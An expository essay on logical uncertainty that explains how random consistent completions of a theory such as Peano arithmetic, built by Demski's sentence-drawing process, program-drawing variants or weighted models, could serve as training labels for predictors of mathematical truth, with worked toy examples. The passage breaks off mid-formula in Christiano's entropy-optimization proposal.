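# Random consistent completions of a theory as training labels for mathematical statements

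## Mathematical statements without labels, and what a completion is

A predictor of mathematical truth is a program that takes a mathematical statement and returns a probability that it is true. The usual way to build one is supervised learning. Developers collect many statements, label each one "true" or "false", and adjust the program until it gives high probability to the correct labels. But for much of mathematics, nobody has the correct labels. Some statements would take too much computation to settle, and others neither follow from the accepted axioms nor contradict them.

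One proposal from mathematical logic for filling the gap is to start from the axioms and add further statements at random, skipping any that would produce a contradiction, until every statement in the language is marked true or false. The result is a *completion* of the axioms. Its marks agree with everything provable, never contradict one another, and cover the statements that nobody can settle. Because the marks also depend partly on chance, a predictor trained on them learns something other than truth, and working out what it learns takes some logic and probability theory.

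### Training on checkable sentences

The obvious alternative is to train only on statements that have labels. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers this approach in *Learning and logic*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital. The trainer draws sentences simple enough to evaluate, has the learner assign each one a probability, and adjusts the learner to increase the log probability it assigns to the correct answer. The user then applies the trained learner to sentences that nobody can evaluate. Christiano's toy example is a program f that is easy to define but too slow to run in practice. The learner has to estimate the probability that f(x, y) = 1 after training only on programs fast enough to run.

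This requires a strong form of transfer, because the user must trust the learner on sentences too complex to evaluate, and it has had no training on those. Christiano doubts that learning algorithms will transfer reliably to a domain where no one can tell whether they are transferring correctly. Testing this would require labels for the complex sentences, and the scheme was proposed because those labels are missing. Judging arbitrary sentences is also hard to transfer. Christiano grants that a learner might extend multiplication from small cases to large ones, since multiplication is simple. But judging arbitrary sentences takes a wide range of abilities, so a good estimator will be complex and messy, and Christiano would be "completely unsurprised" to find models that do well on easy sentences and behave pathologically on hard ones. Christiano also thinks that training on people's best guesses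 about hard sentences would not help much, because the learner would then be predicting the guesses.

No experiment stands behind this argument, and it does not establish that transfer fails. What it does establish is that the user would have to take success on faith, and a more capable learner does not change that. Labels from a completion would remove the split between practice and use, since a completion marks hard sentences as well as easy ones. (Whether anyone can compute the marks is another matter.)

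### Theories, proofs and two kinds of missing label

We need a few definitions from logic to say exactly which labels are missing. A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language with no free variables. For example, "every number is even or odd" is a sentence, but "x is even" is not, because its truth depends on x. A *theory*, written T, is a set of sentences taken as axioms, together with everything that follows from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. PA also has an induction axiom for every property expressible in its language: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

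A *proof* is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can check whether a list is a proof. The sentences that T proves are its theorems. T is *consistent* if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless as a source of labels because it proves every sentence. A sentence is *undecidable* in T, or independent of T, if T proves neither the sentence nor its negation.

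Some statements lack labels only because finding them would take too much computation. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. The digit isn't random, but as far as Yuan knew, nobody had the computing power to find it. As Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence*, PA can prove the output of any terminating computation, using a step-by-step record of the computation as the proof. PA can therefore prove either "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7" or its negation, but a proof written this way would be too long for anyone to write down.

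More computing power would not help with the sentence "PA is consistent", because a computer could list the theorems of PA forever without reaching the sentence or its negation. Logicians code proofs as numbers, which lets them express the sentence in arithmetic as the claim that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of PA. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA, if consistent, cannot prove this claim. PA cannot prove the negation either, because the negation is false and the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms, so everything PA proves is true of them.

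Some undecidable sentences have ordinary mathematical content and are not self-referential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes several, including a finite version of Ramsey's theorem on colourings of graphs, which Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 to be unprovable in PA. Undecidability is always relative to a theory, and the entry cautions against reading Gödel as having found truths that nobody can prove. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 with a stronger induction principle, and anyone who accepts that principle can label "PA is consistent" as true. But the stronger theory has undecidable sentences of its own, because Gödel's first theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it, applies to every consistent theory that has mechanically checkable axioms and contains a modest amount of arithmetic.

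A reasoner with limited means may be unable to tell the two kinds apart. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) imagines a mathematician who can hold only a limited set of sentences in mind. This mathematician may be as unsure of a sentence whose proof has to pass through sentences outside the set as of one independent of PA. A later proof can show which kind a sentence is. When Yuan wrote, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a standard example of a statement that mathematicians thought likely or unlikely but could not settle. It now has a label, because on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people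 compiled the code and several independent checking programs accepted the proof within about a day.

Such late proofs partly answer Christiano's worry, because we can use them to score the probability that a predictor gave before the proof existed. But this test is skewed, because it covers only the hard sentences that somebody managed to prove or refute, and these may well differ from the rest. Sentences undecidable in PA will never have a proof or refutation in PA against which to score a prediction.

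### Completions

A *completion* of a theory T, written T*, is a consistent extension of T that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. To use T* as a source of labels, we label every sentence in T* "true" and every other sentence "false".

Every consistent theory T has at least one completion. To construct one, we list all the sentences of the language, which is possible because each is a finite string of symbols. Starting from T, we go through the list in order and add each sentence that is consistent with the set built so far. The final set is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many sentences, so the set would already have been inconsistent at some finite stage, which the procedure prevents. For every sentence, the final set also contains either that sentence or its negation. The procedure rejects a sentence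 only if the set built so far proves its negation, so if it rejected both a sentence and its negation, the set would prove both by the later rejection and be inconsistent.

A completion of PA exists as a mathematical object, even though each step of the procedure above requires a consistency test that no program can carry out in general. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, which is often summarized as "arithmetic can never be complete." The theorem applies only to theories with mechanically checkable axioms, and a completion of PA is not such a theory.

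PA has a great many completions. An undecidable sentence contradicts nothing that PA proves, and neither does its negation, so one can add either "PA is consistent" or "PA is inconsistent" and still have a consistent theory. Each of these theories has a completion, and the two completions disagree. The axioms are still mechanically checkable after one is added, so Gödel's first theorem applies to each extended theory. Each therefore has an undecidable sentence and can be extended in two ways, as can the resulting theories. Repeating this produces a tree with as many infinite paths as there are infinite sequences of coin tosses, and every path leads to at least one completion.

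Only one completion is the set of sentences true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A completion that contains "PA is inconsistent" is free of contradiction, even though that sentence is false. It describes a different *model* of PA, meaning a different collection of objects in which all the axioms hold. This model contains the ordinary numbers and extra elements beyond all of them, one of which serves as the code for a proof of a contradiction. The axioms of PA cannot rule out such models. Labels from a random completion are therefore correct for every statement that PA decides, because all completions agree on those, but they are an unreliable guide to truth for the rest.

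### Coherence and Gaifman's theorem

If a completion is random, each sentence has some probability of belonging to it. These probabilities obey laws, which logicians sum up in the notion of *coherence*. Let P be a function that gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1. In the definition that Garrabrant and colleagues use, P is coherent with respect to T if it meets two requirements:

- if T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
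- if T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The other familiar rules follow. A sentence and its negation exclude each other, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1. If T proves φ and ψ equivalent, then it also proves that exactly one of φ and "not ψ" holds, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) = 1, and hence P(φ) = P(ψ). Splitting φ into the cases where ψ holds and where it fails gives P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Yuan instead takes this last rule as an axiom.

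Rudolf Carnap had begun the programme of putting probabilities on formal sentences, but for a small language without quantifiers ("for all", "there is"). As Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, recount, it was Haim Gaifman who extended the idea to full first-order languages and arbitrary probabilities. The result that matters here goes back to Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*: every coherent P is a weighted mixture of completions. That is, one can spread a total weight of 1 over the completions of T in such a way that, for every sentence φ,

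P(φ) = the total weight of the completions that contain φ.

Conversely, any weighting of the completions defines a coherent P by this formula. Every completion contains every theorem, so theorems get probability 1. If φ and ψ exclude each other, no completion contains both, and a completion contains "φ or ψ" exactly when it contains one of them, so their probabilities add. Any procedure that builds completions at random therefore gives coherent probabilities.

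Gaifman's direction starts from a coherent P and a list of all sentences in the language. There are 2^n ways to mark the first n sentences true or false. Each marking corresponds to a conjunction, to which P assigns a probability. These probabilities sum to 1, and a marking that contradicts T gets 0. Marking the next sentence splits each probability into two parts that add up to the old value, by the splitting rule above. The probabilities at successive stages therefore fit together, and a standard theorem of measure theory extends them to a single probability measure on infinite markings, with all of its weight on completions. When there are infinitely many completions, a single one may have weight zero. The weight then belongs to sets of completions, such as the set of all those that contain φ.

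All completions of PA agree about the digit of π, so by the theorem every coherent P gives probability 1 to its actual value and 0 to the other nine. Giving each value a probability of 1/10 is therefore incoherent, even though it seems sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent P as the state of knowledge that a reasoner could reach by thinking forever. Of the two kinds of unlabeled statement, only undecidable sentences can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 under a coherent P.

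### A toy theory with three completions

For example, consider a very small theory whose language has two atomic sentences, p and q, and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Its one axiom is "p implies q". Two atoms allow four combinations of truth values, and the axiom rules out the one where p is true and q is false. Each of the other three fixes the truth value of every sentence in the language, so the theory has exactly three completions. We can give them weights a, b and c, which are nonnegative and sum to 1.

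| Completion | p | q | p and q | p implies q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | true | true | a |
| B | false | true | false | true | b |
| C | false | false | false | true | c |

Both p and q are undecidable here, since each is in some completions but not others. Adding up the weights gives P(p) = a and P(q) = a + b, while the axiom has probability a + b + c = 1. With equal weights, P(p) = 1/3 and P(q) = 2/3. Gaifman's theorem also lets us recover the weights from a coherent P, as a = P(p), b = P(q) − P(p) and c = 1 − P(q).

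Suppose P(p) = 0.6 and P(q) = 0.5. The recovered weight b would be −0.1, so no mixture of completions yields these numbers. Betting at these probabilities also loses money. Someone who holds them should be willing to buy a ticket for 0.60 that is worth 1 if p is true, and to sell one for 0.50 that is worth 1 if q is true. That person loses 0.10 in completions A and C, and 1.10 in completion B.

Coherence requires P(p) to be no greater than P(q) but otherwise leaves the weights open, and equal weights have no special status. A random procedure for building completions therefore needs some rule to set a, b and c, such as favouring short sentences, and two coherent procedures can assign different probabilities to p.

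## Building a completion from random sentences

In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) builds a completion by drawing sentences at random forever and discarding any that contradict the ones already kept. Each run produces one completion. We call P(φ), the chance that a run's completion contains φ, the *completion probability* of φ.

### Draw, check, keep

The process needs a source of random sentences, and Demski uses a random grammar. It builds a sentence from the outside in, choosing a connective, a quantifier or an atomic formula with fixed chances and then filling any gaps in the same way. Demski's language has infinitely many predicate symbols p1, p2, p3 and so on, so the grammar also has to write out a number. At each step it adds one of the ten digits, each with chance 1/11, or stops, also with chance 1/11. Suppose it picks "not" with chance 1/5 and a predicate symbol without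 arguments with chance 1/5. Then "not p7" comes up with chance 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/3,025, and "not p42", which has one more digit, is eleven times rarer. (If the grammar produces a formula with free variables, we can discard it and draw again.)

The *sentence distribution* μ gives the probability μ(φ) that a single draw yields the sentence φ. Every sentence has a positive probability, and longer sentences usually have smaller ones. Hahn's restatement of the process uses no grammar and makes μ(φ) proportional to 2^−length, so each extra unit of length halves the probability.

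The process then runs as follows.

1. Start with the axioms of T.
2. Draw a sentence from μ, independently of all earlier draws.
3. If T and the sentences kept so far together refute the new sentence, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
4. Go back to step 2, without end.

Demski starts with no axioms, which is the special case where T contains only the truths of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues' variant starts from T, which is also the right choice for labeling statements of arithmetic.

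Take PA as the theory. If the process first draws "0 = 1", it discards the sentence because PA refutes it. If it then draws "2 + 2 = 4", it keeps the sentence, which adds nothing because PA already proves it. But an early draw can also fix the labels of many later sentences. Suppose the process next draws "PA is inconsistent". PA and the sentences kept so far don't refute it, so the process keeps it and will reject "PA is consistent" from then on. It will also reject "ZFC is consistent", where ZFC is the standard theory of sets, because PA proves that if ZFC is consistent then so is PA. If the process had drawn "ZFC is consistent" first, it would have labeled both consistency statements true.

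Step 3 relies on the same consistency test as the list procedure of the previous section, so no program can run the process as it stands. (Demski also gives a Monte Carlo procedure, based on ever longer searches for contradictions, whose estimates approach P.)

### Why every sentence gets a label

A sentence φ has a final label once the process draws it. If the process keeps φ, the label is "true". If it discards φ, the kept sentences together with T already prove "not φ", so the label is "false". Later draws can't change the label, because they only add sentences and can't undo a proof. The label may well be final sooner, if the kept sentences prove or refute φ before the process draws it.

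So it only remains to check that φ will appear. The chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − μ(φ))^n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so φ eventually appears with probability 1. For "not p7" in the example above, the average wait is 3,025 draws, and the chance that it hasn't appeared after 30,000 draws is about 1 in 20,000. When the process discards φ, the same reasoning shows that "not φ" will eventually appear, and the process will keep it because no consistent addition can now refute it.

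A language has countably many sentences, and countably many events that each have probability 1 all occur together with probability 1. So with probability 1, the set of kept sentences contains φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ. The set is also consistent, for the same reason as the set built from a list, so it is a completion of T.

However, no finite number of draws completes the theory. Gödel's theorem still applies to PA plus the kept sentences, so some sentence remains undecided.

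Hahn's version also skips sentences that already follow from those kept. This doesn't change the result, because those sentences add no information and skipping them doesn't affect the relative chances of drawing the sentences that do. It also makes small examples much easier to calculate.

### Why the probabilities are coherent

Coherence already follows from Gaifman's theorem. Demski also proves it directly, and the proof is short enough to follow in full. It establishes four rules, stated here for a theory T:

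- P(A) = 0 if T refutes A;
- P(A) = 1 if T proves A;
- P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B;
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

These rules imply the definition of coherence. If T proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A and B) = 0, so the equation for sums becomes P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The process never keeps a sentence that T refutes, so such sentences have probability 0. A theorem of T can never contradict a consistent set that includes T, so the process keeps it whenever it comes up. Since each theorem comes up with probability 1, it also has probability 1 of being kept.

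Suppose that A implies B and that the process has kept A. Any sentence that contradicts B also contradicts A, so the process will discard it. B therefore stays consistent with the kept sentences, and the process will keep B when it eventually draws it. Every completion that contains A also contains B, so B is at least as probable as A. By the same argument, a completion contains everything that follows from its members.

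For the equation, we need to know which completions contain "A or B" and which contain "A and B". A completion with A or with B in it also contains "A or B", since each implies it. Conversely, a completion that contains "A or B" cannot contain both "not A" and "not B", and because it takes a side on every sentence, it must contain A or B. So P(A or B) is the chance that a run keeps at least one of the two. Similar reasoning shows that P(A and B) is the chance that a run keeps both. Adding the chance of A to the chance of B counts the runs that keep both twice, so

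P(A) + P(B) = P(at least one) + P(both),

which is the equation we wanted.

The proof requires the sentence distribution only to give every sentence a positive probability. It doesn't use the fact that short sentences are more likely to be drawn. Coherence comes from the consistency test and from drawing sentences indefinitely.

### A floor under every consistent sentence

The process has a further property that coherence alone does not guarantee. If φ is consistent with T, then

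P(φ) ≥ μ(φ).

This is because φ might be the first sentence drawn, which happens with probability μ(φ). The process then has only T to check φ against, so it keeps φ. If "not φ" is also consistent with T, then by the same argument P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(not φ). Every undecidable sentence therefore gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Hahn's note lists a floor of this sort, 2^−length, among the properties wanted in a prior, to avoid "negligibly small probabilities" for anything that might turn out to be true. If a reasoner gives φ probability 0, ordinary updating can never raise it, because the probability of φ given evidence E is P(φ and E)/P(E), and the numerator is 0 for every E. The floor also lets us condition on any consistent sentence without dividing by zero.

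The lower bound on a long sentence's probability is very small. Under Hahn's weighting, it is only about 10^-30 for a sentence of length 100. But the sentence's actual probability can be much higher. If a short consistent sentence ψ implies φ, then P(φ) ≥ P(ψ) ≥ μ(ψ), so the lower bound for ψ also applies to φ. Rewriting a sentence in a longer equivalent form makes it less likely to be drawn but doesn't change its probability of being in the completion.

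A false sentence also has a positive probability of being labeled true if it is consistent with the theory. "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA, so a fixed share of runs label it true, even though PA proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of a contradiction. Demski acknowledges that, in general, the probability of a universal statement need not approach 1 as more of its instances are confirmed.

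### The complaint about Solomonoff's prior

Demski arrived at the process through a difficulty with an older prior, due to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory. Solomonoff's prior assigns each string of bits the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with that string when fed random bits. This prior is attractive because it *multiplicatively dominates* every computable distribution, meaning that for each one there is a constant α > 0 such that Solomonoff's probability for any string x exceeds α times the other distribution's probability for x. Reaching the same conclusions from Solomonoff's prior therefore takes at most a fixed amount of extra evidence.

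If we number all mathematical sentences and let bit n record whether sentence n is true, this prior does not connect the bits according to what the sentences mean. Suppose "p and q" is sentence 12 and p is sentence 30. Someone who accepts "p and q" sets bit 12 to 1 and updates. The update keeps the many programs that print a 1 in place 12 and a 0 in place 30, so p still has a probability below 1, although it follows from "p and q".

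Demski also objects that the computer prints its bits in order, whereas a program that lists the consequences of some axioms finds them in the order their proofs turn up, and in general no program can rearrange that list into numerical order. Programs could instead print pairs of a place and a bit, in any order, but then there must be a rule for programs that print both 0 and 1 for the same place. Demski considers keeping the earliest value, dropping the whole program, and keeping the latest value. The last option covers the most programs but yields a distribution that no algorithm can approximate, and none of the three connects the bit for "p and q" to the bit for p.

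Drawing sentences at random deals with both difficulties. The order of the draws does not depend on any numbering. Once "p and q" is in the kept set, the consistency test always rejects "not p", so p has probability 1.

The test also improves on Demski's first attempt. In a mailing-list post, *prior over assertions*, Demski (2009) proposed weighting whole sets of axioms by their simplicity and throwing out any set that leads to a contradiction. The post compares such a set to a computer with a "self-destruct" command, because a contradiction withdraws everything the set has produced. A finite set of axioms can also leave a given sentence undecided. The 2012 process discards only the sentence that causes the contradiction and keeps drawing, so it never has to start over and it labels every sentence.

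It is less certain how much of Solomonoff's strength survives. Demski encodes bit strings as sentences and conjectures that the resulting prior is *exponentially equivalent* to the version that drops self-contradicting programs. Each prior would then need at most a constant multiple of the evidence the other needs, which is a weaker guarantee than needing at most a constant amount more. The paper gives reasons to expect this equivalence but doesn't prove it.

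### The toy theory, drawn at random

The toy theory from the previous section, with the atoms p and q and the axiom "p implies q", is small enough to work out by hand. Let the process draw only the four literals p, "not p", q and "not q", each with chance 1/4. It never draws a compound sentence, but once it has settled p and q, every compound sentence follows or fails. We can ignore draws that add nothing and go through the possible first draws:

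- p, with chance 1/4. The axiom forces q, which gives completion A (p and q both true).
- "not p", with chance 1/4. Now q is open, and q and "not q" are equally likely to come next. Completions B (p false, q true) and C (both false) get 1/8 each.
- q, with chance 1/4. Now p is open, so A and B get 1/8 each.
- "not q", with chance 1/4. The axiom forces "not p", which gives C.

The total probabilities are 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 for A, 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 for B, and 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 for C. Completion B is the least likely because no single draw leads directly to it.

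We can also fix the order in advance. If the process always settles p first, with a fair coin, half of the runs end in A, and the other half divide equally between B and C. If it always settles q first, half end in C and the rest divide between A and B.

| Rule | A | B | C | P(p) | P(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four literals, equal chances | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| p always first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
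| q always first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Every row is coherent, but p is true in half of the runs under one rule and in a quarter under another. The atom that comes first is true with probability 1/2, and the axiom then moves the other atom's probability away from 1/2. The top row is the average of the two fixed orders, because the first draw is equally likely to concern p or q.

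Equal weights seem to avoid the question of order. One can get them here by drawing "not p" and q with probability about 0.289 each, and p and "not q" with probability about 0.211 each, but there is no reason to choose those numbers unless one already wants equal weights. A more direct method is to list the sentences of interest and choose uniformly among all consistent ways of marking them true or false. An objection raised in the online discussion of *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, about a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that the result depends heavily on which sentences are on the list and does not converge as the list grows.

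The toy theory shows why. If we add an unconstrained atom r to the language and put the sentence "p and r" on the list next to p and q, A accounts for two markings, because the new sentence can be true or false when p is true. B and C still account for one each, so P(p) rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Adding "p and s", where s is another unconstrained atom, raises it to 2/3, and then adding "not p and r" lowers it to 1/2. The list can continue this way forever, so the probability need not converge. Demski's process avoids the problem by fixing μ for the whole language at the outset.

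The probabilities also depend on when the axiom is introduced. If we run the process on the four literals with no axiom, each of the four combinations of truth values gets probability 1/4. Conditioning on "p implies q" afterward removes the combination with p true and q false, and the other three rise to 1/3 each. With the axiom in force from the first draw, they got 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. A comment in the workshop discussion gives another example with three atoms a, b and c, exactly one of which is true. Conditioning on that fact afterward gives each atom 1/3, whereas settling a, b and c in turn with the fact already in force gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

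Conditioning does not remove order dependence, though. In an example from a reply in that discussion, the process also draws the sentence "exactly one of a, b and c is true", after settling a but before settling b and c. Conditioning on this sentence also gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Such cases will arise because a full grammar often produces compound sentences.

### What remains free

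The choice of grammar affects the labels, even when an added sentence seems to add nothing, because a sentence with many short equivalents has more chances of being drawn in some form than a sentence with few. Suppose the process in the toy theory can also draw "p and q", with all five sentences equally likely. Given the axiom, "p and q" is equivalent to p, so p now has two chances of being drawn where "not p" has one. The weights of A, B and C become 8/15, 1/6 and 3/10, and P(p) rises from 3/8 to 8/15.

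Length weighting affects the order in which sentences are drawn. Let w be the chance that a draw concerns p rather than q, with each literal still as likely as its negation. The calculation above then gives P(p) = (1 + w)/4. With equal chances, w = 1/2 and P(p) = 3/8. If q has a name one unit longer and each unit halves the chance, then w = 2/3 and P(p) = 5/12. If the extra unit is a digit in Demski's grammar, which divides the chance by eleven, then w = 11/12 and P(p) = 23/48, close to the 1/2 that p gets when it is always drawn first. Steeper weighting makes the process more like going through the sentences in order of length, which Hahn's note shows can distort frequencies.

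The choice of symbols also affects the probabilities. Take a single atom p that no axiom constrains, and let the process draw only p and "not p", with a weight that halves for each additional symbol. Since "not p" is one symbol longer, P(p) = 2/3. Someone else might describe the same situation with an atom r that means "not p". In that language r gets 2/3, and "not r", which is equivalent to p, gets 1/3. Hahn removes this asymmetry by using a notion of length on which a sentence and its negation have equal weight, but no such convention determines which notions should have short names.

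## Building a completion from random programs or models

When a process draws single sentences, a sentence's probability depends on how it is written in the language, and each draw adds at most one sentence to the completion. Garrabrant and colleagues change both features by drawing computer programs instead. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process keeps or discards the whole list.

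### Drawing programs

The programs run on a universal computer U, as in Solomonoff's prior. Its input is an infinite string b of coin tosses. The string begins with a program, in a code that marks where the program ends, and the remaining bits are the program's data. A given k-bit program therefore has probability 2^−k. We write U(b) for the set of sentences that U prints on input b.

Algorithm 1, which builds the completion T*, works like this:

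1. Start with T* = T.
2. Toss coins to get a new string b.
3. If T* and all of U(b) are consistent together, add all of U(b) to T*. Otherwise add none of it.
4. Go back to step 2, without end.

Suppose T is PA. Drawing a program that prints only "PA is inconsistent" has the same effect as drawing that sentence. A program that lists the theorems of PA adds nothing. A program that prints "ZFC is consistent" and then, a billion steps later, "0 = 1" also adds nothing to T*, because its list is inconsistent with PA. If the language also has unconstrained atoms p0, p1, p2, ..., another program can copy its data, printing pn when data bit n is 1 and "not pn" when it is 0. One draw of that program can settle infinitely many atoms. But if the process has already kept p3, it will accept the program's list only when data bit 3 is 1, which happens half the time.

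The result is again a completion with probability 1, so the probabilities are coherent. The argument for single sentences still applies, because for every sentence some program prints only that sentence, and that program is eventually drawn.

A consistent sentence φ now has probability at least 2^−k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints only φ, because that program might come first. Switching to another universal computer lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a translator, so it lowers this bound by at most a fixed factor, the same for every sentence. Under length weighting, by contrast, a long name for a concept lowers the bound further each time it occurs in a sentence.

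A finite list of sentences has the same effect as the conjunction of its members, so drawing finite lists does nothing that drawing single sentences could not. For example, in the toy theory with the axiom "p implies q", the process might draw from five equally likely lists: each of the four literals alone, and the pair "not p" and q. The pair leads directly to completion B (p false, q true). The weights of A, B and C become 4/15, 7/15 and 4/15, so B goes from the least likely completion to the most likely. Adding the single sentence "not p and q" instead of the pair would give the same weights. Infinite lists are different because they have no conjunction.

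### Infinitely many axioms in one draw

Suppose T contains only PA's basic axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, without induction. A short program can print the induction axiom for every property expressible in the language. If this program has k bits, the process draws it first with probability 2^−k and then keeps the entire list, because the natural numbers satisfy T and every axiom on the list. The completion therefore contains every induction axiom with probability at least 2^−k.

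Drawing single sentences gives no such guarantee. By a classical theorem, no consistent finite set of sentences in the language of arithmetic implies all the induction axioms. So after any finite number of draws, at least one induction axiom is still unproved, and a later draw can add its negation. Looking at the first few draws therefore can't show that the whole scheme has positive probability under Demski's process, though this argument doesn't show that the probability is 0.

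A positive probability for the whole scheme also allows learning. As n grows, the probability that the completion contains the first n induction axioms falls towards the probability that it contains all of them. That limit is positive, so the ratio of the two probabilities tends to 1. Someone who accepts more and more of the axioms, and updates each time, becomes nearly certain of all the rest. (The same argument does not cover a single sentence that begins "for all n", which can fail in a completion that contains every one of its instances.)

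If T is PA, it already includes induction, but other schemes can enter in the same way. For example, a short program can print "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. All of these are true of the natural numbers, so the list is consistent with PA. No single sentence ψ that is consistent with PA can imply all of them. If one did, PA plus ψ would prove the instance for "not ψ", and therefore also prove that PA does not prove "not ψ". This is equivalent to the consistency of PA plus ψ, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

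An endless list doesn't need a stronger consistency test, because a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, and U prints each of them after finitely many steps. A search that alternates between running the kept programs and looking for proofs would find any contradiction that exists. As with single sentences, no program can determine in general whether such a search will ever succeed. Garrabrant and colleagues adopted programs in order to build a time-limited version, which learns certain patterns among theorems before it finds the proofs. They call this property inductive coherence.

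### Drawing a model

A model makes every sentence of the language true or false, and the sentences true in it are consistent. They therefore form a completion, so picking a model labels every sentence at once. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, assign probabilities to sentences by putting weights on models.

Their language is *higher-order*, so it can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. Induction then needs only one axiom, which covers every property at once. A single sentence can therefore express all of the Peano axioms, and giving them positive probability doesn't require an infinite list of axioms.

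Hutter and colleagues work mainly with *separating* models. In a separating model, any two properties that the language can define either agree everywhere or differ on some object that the language can name. (The full definition covers functions of every type.) Some sentences have models but no separating ones. Suppose the language has one name, a, and one basic property, p, and consider the sentence "a has p, but something does not". In any model of this sentence, an object without p is not a, so it has no name. The model is not separating, because p differs from the property that every object has, but the two agree on a, the only named object.

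A probability P meets the *Cournot condition* if P(φ) > 0 for every sentence φ that has a separating model. The strong version requires this for every sentence that has a model. The condition is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot and the principle that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. Read in the other direction, the principle means that whatever is possible should have positive probability. Demski's floor is a condition of the strong kind, since it covers every sentence consistent with the axioms.

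To prove that a probability of the weaker kind exists, Hutter and colleagues construct one:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model, as χ1, χ2, χ3 and so on.
2. For each i, choose a separating model Mi in which χi is true.
3. Give Mi the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), that is, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. If the same model comes up more than once, add its weights.
4. Let P(φ) be the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true.

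The weights sum to 1 because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so everything after the initial 1 cancels in the sum. The Cournot condition holds because χi is true in Mi and so has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)). To sample a completion, we could pick a random number u between 0 and 1, round 1/u down to a whole number i, and label every sentence by its truth value in Mi.

This sampling involves no consistency test, but no program can decide in general which sentences belong on the list in step 1, and assigning the labels requires knowing which sentences are true in Mi. The proof shows that a suitable P exists but does not give a way to compute it.

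The same construction with arbitrary models instead of separating ones gives a probability that meets the strong condition. Hutter and colleagues prefer the weaker condition because the strong one can conflict with the Gaifman condition, which ties the probability of a "for all" sentence to the probabilities of its instances. In a model of the Peano axioms where "PA is inconsistent" is true, the number that codes the contradiction has no name, because every numerical term stands for an ordinary number. The property of coding a contradiction then differs from the property that nothing has, but the two agree on every number with a name, so the model is not separating. If we use only separating models of the Peano axioms, "PA is inconsistent" gets probability 0, whereas Demski's process labels it true in a fixed share of runs.

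The construction's weakness as a source of labels is that step 2 leaves so much open. If χ1 is a logical truth, M1 can be any separating model, and every sentence true in M1 gets probability at least 1/2, even if it is unrelated to χ1. The toy theory has no functions to separate, so all three models are eligible. If the list begins with p, q and "not q", then p forces A, which gets weight 1/2, and "not q" forces C, which gets 1/12. q's weight of 1/6 can go to either A or B, and the remaining 1/4 depends on later sentences and further choices.

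A second theorem in the paper shows how to spread the weight more evenly. A probability meets the Cournot condition exactly when it is a mixture, with positive weights, of probabilities P1, P2, P3, …, where each Pi gives χi probability 1. In the extreme case, Pi puts all its weight on a single model. We could instead draw a sentence χi from the list and build a completion of T plus χi by another random process, so that sentences unrelated to χi don't depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

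### Christiano's optimization

Christiano's proposals from 2013 and 2014 are meant to be something a computer could run. Among the properties that Hahn's workshop note asks of a prior are that it should be computable and that one should be able to approximate quickly the effect of a new axiom. With that in mind, Christiano suggested choosing the probabilities by optimization over a finite set S of sentences. S contains a logical truth, and it contains the negation of each of its members. The probabilities have to meet a relaxed form of coherence:

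- the logical truth has probability 1;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), if S contains all three sentences;
- P(φ) = P(ψ), if someone can prove φ and ψ equivalent using only sentences in S.

Among the assignments that meet these conditions, Christiano's proposal selects the one that maximizes an entropy-like quantity,

−Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ),

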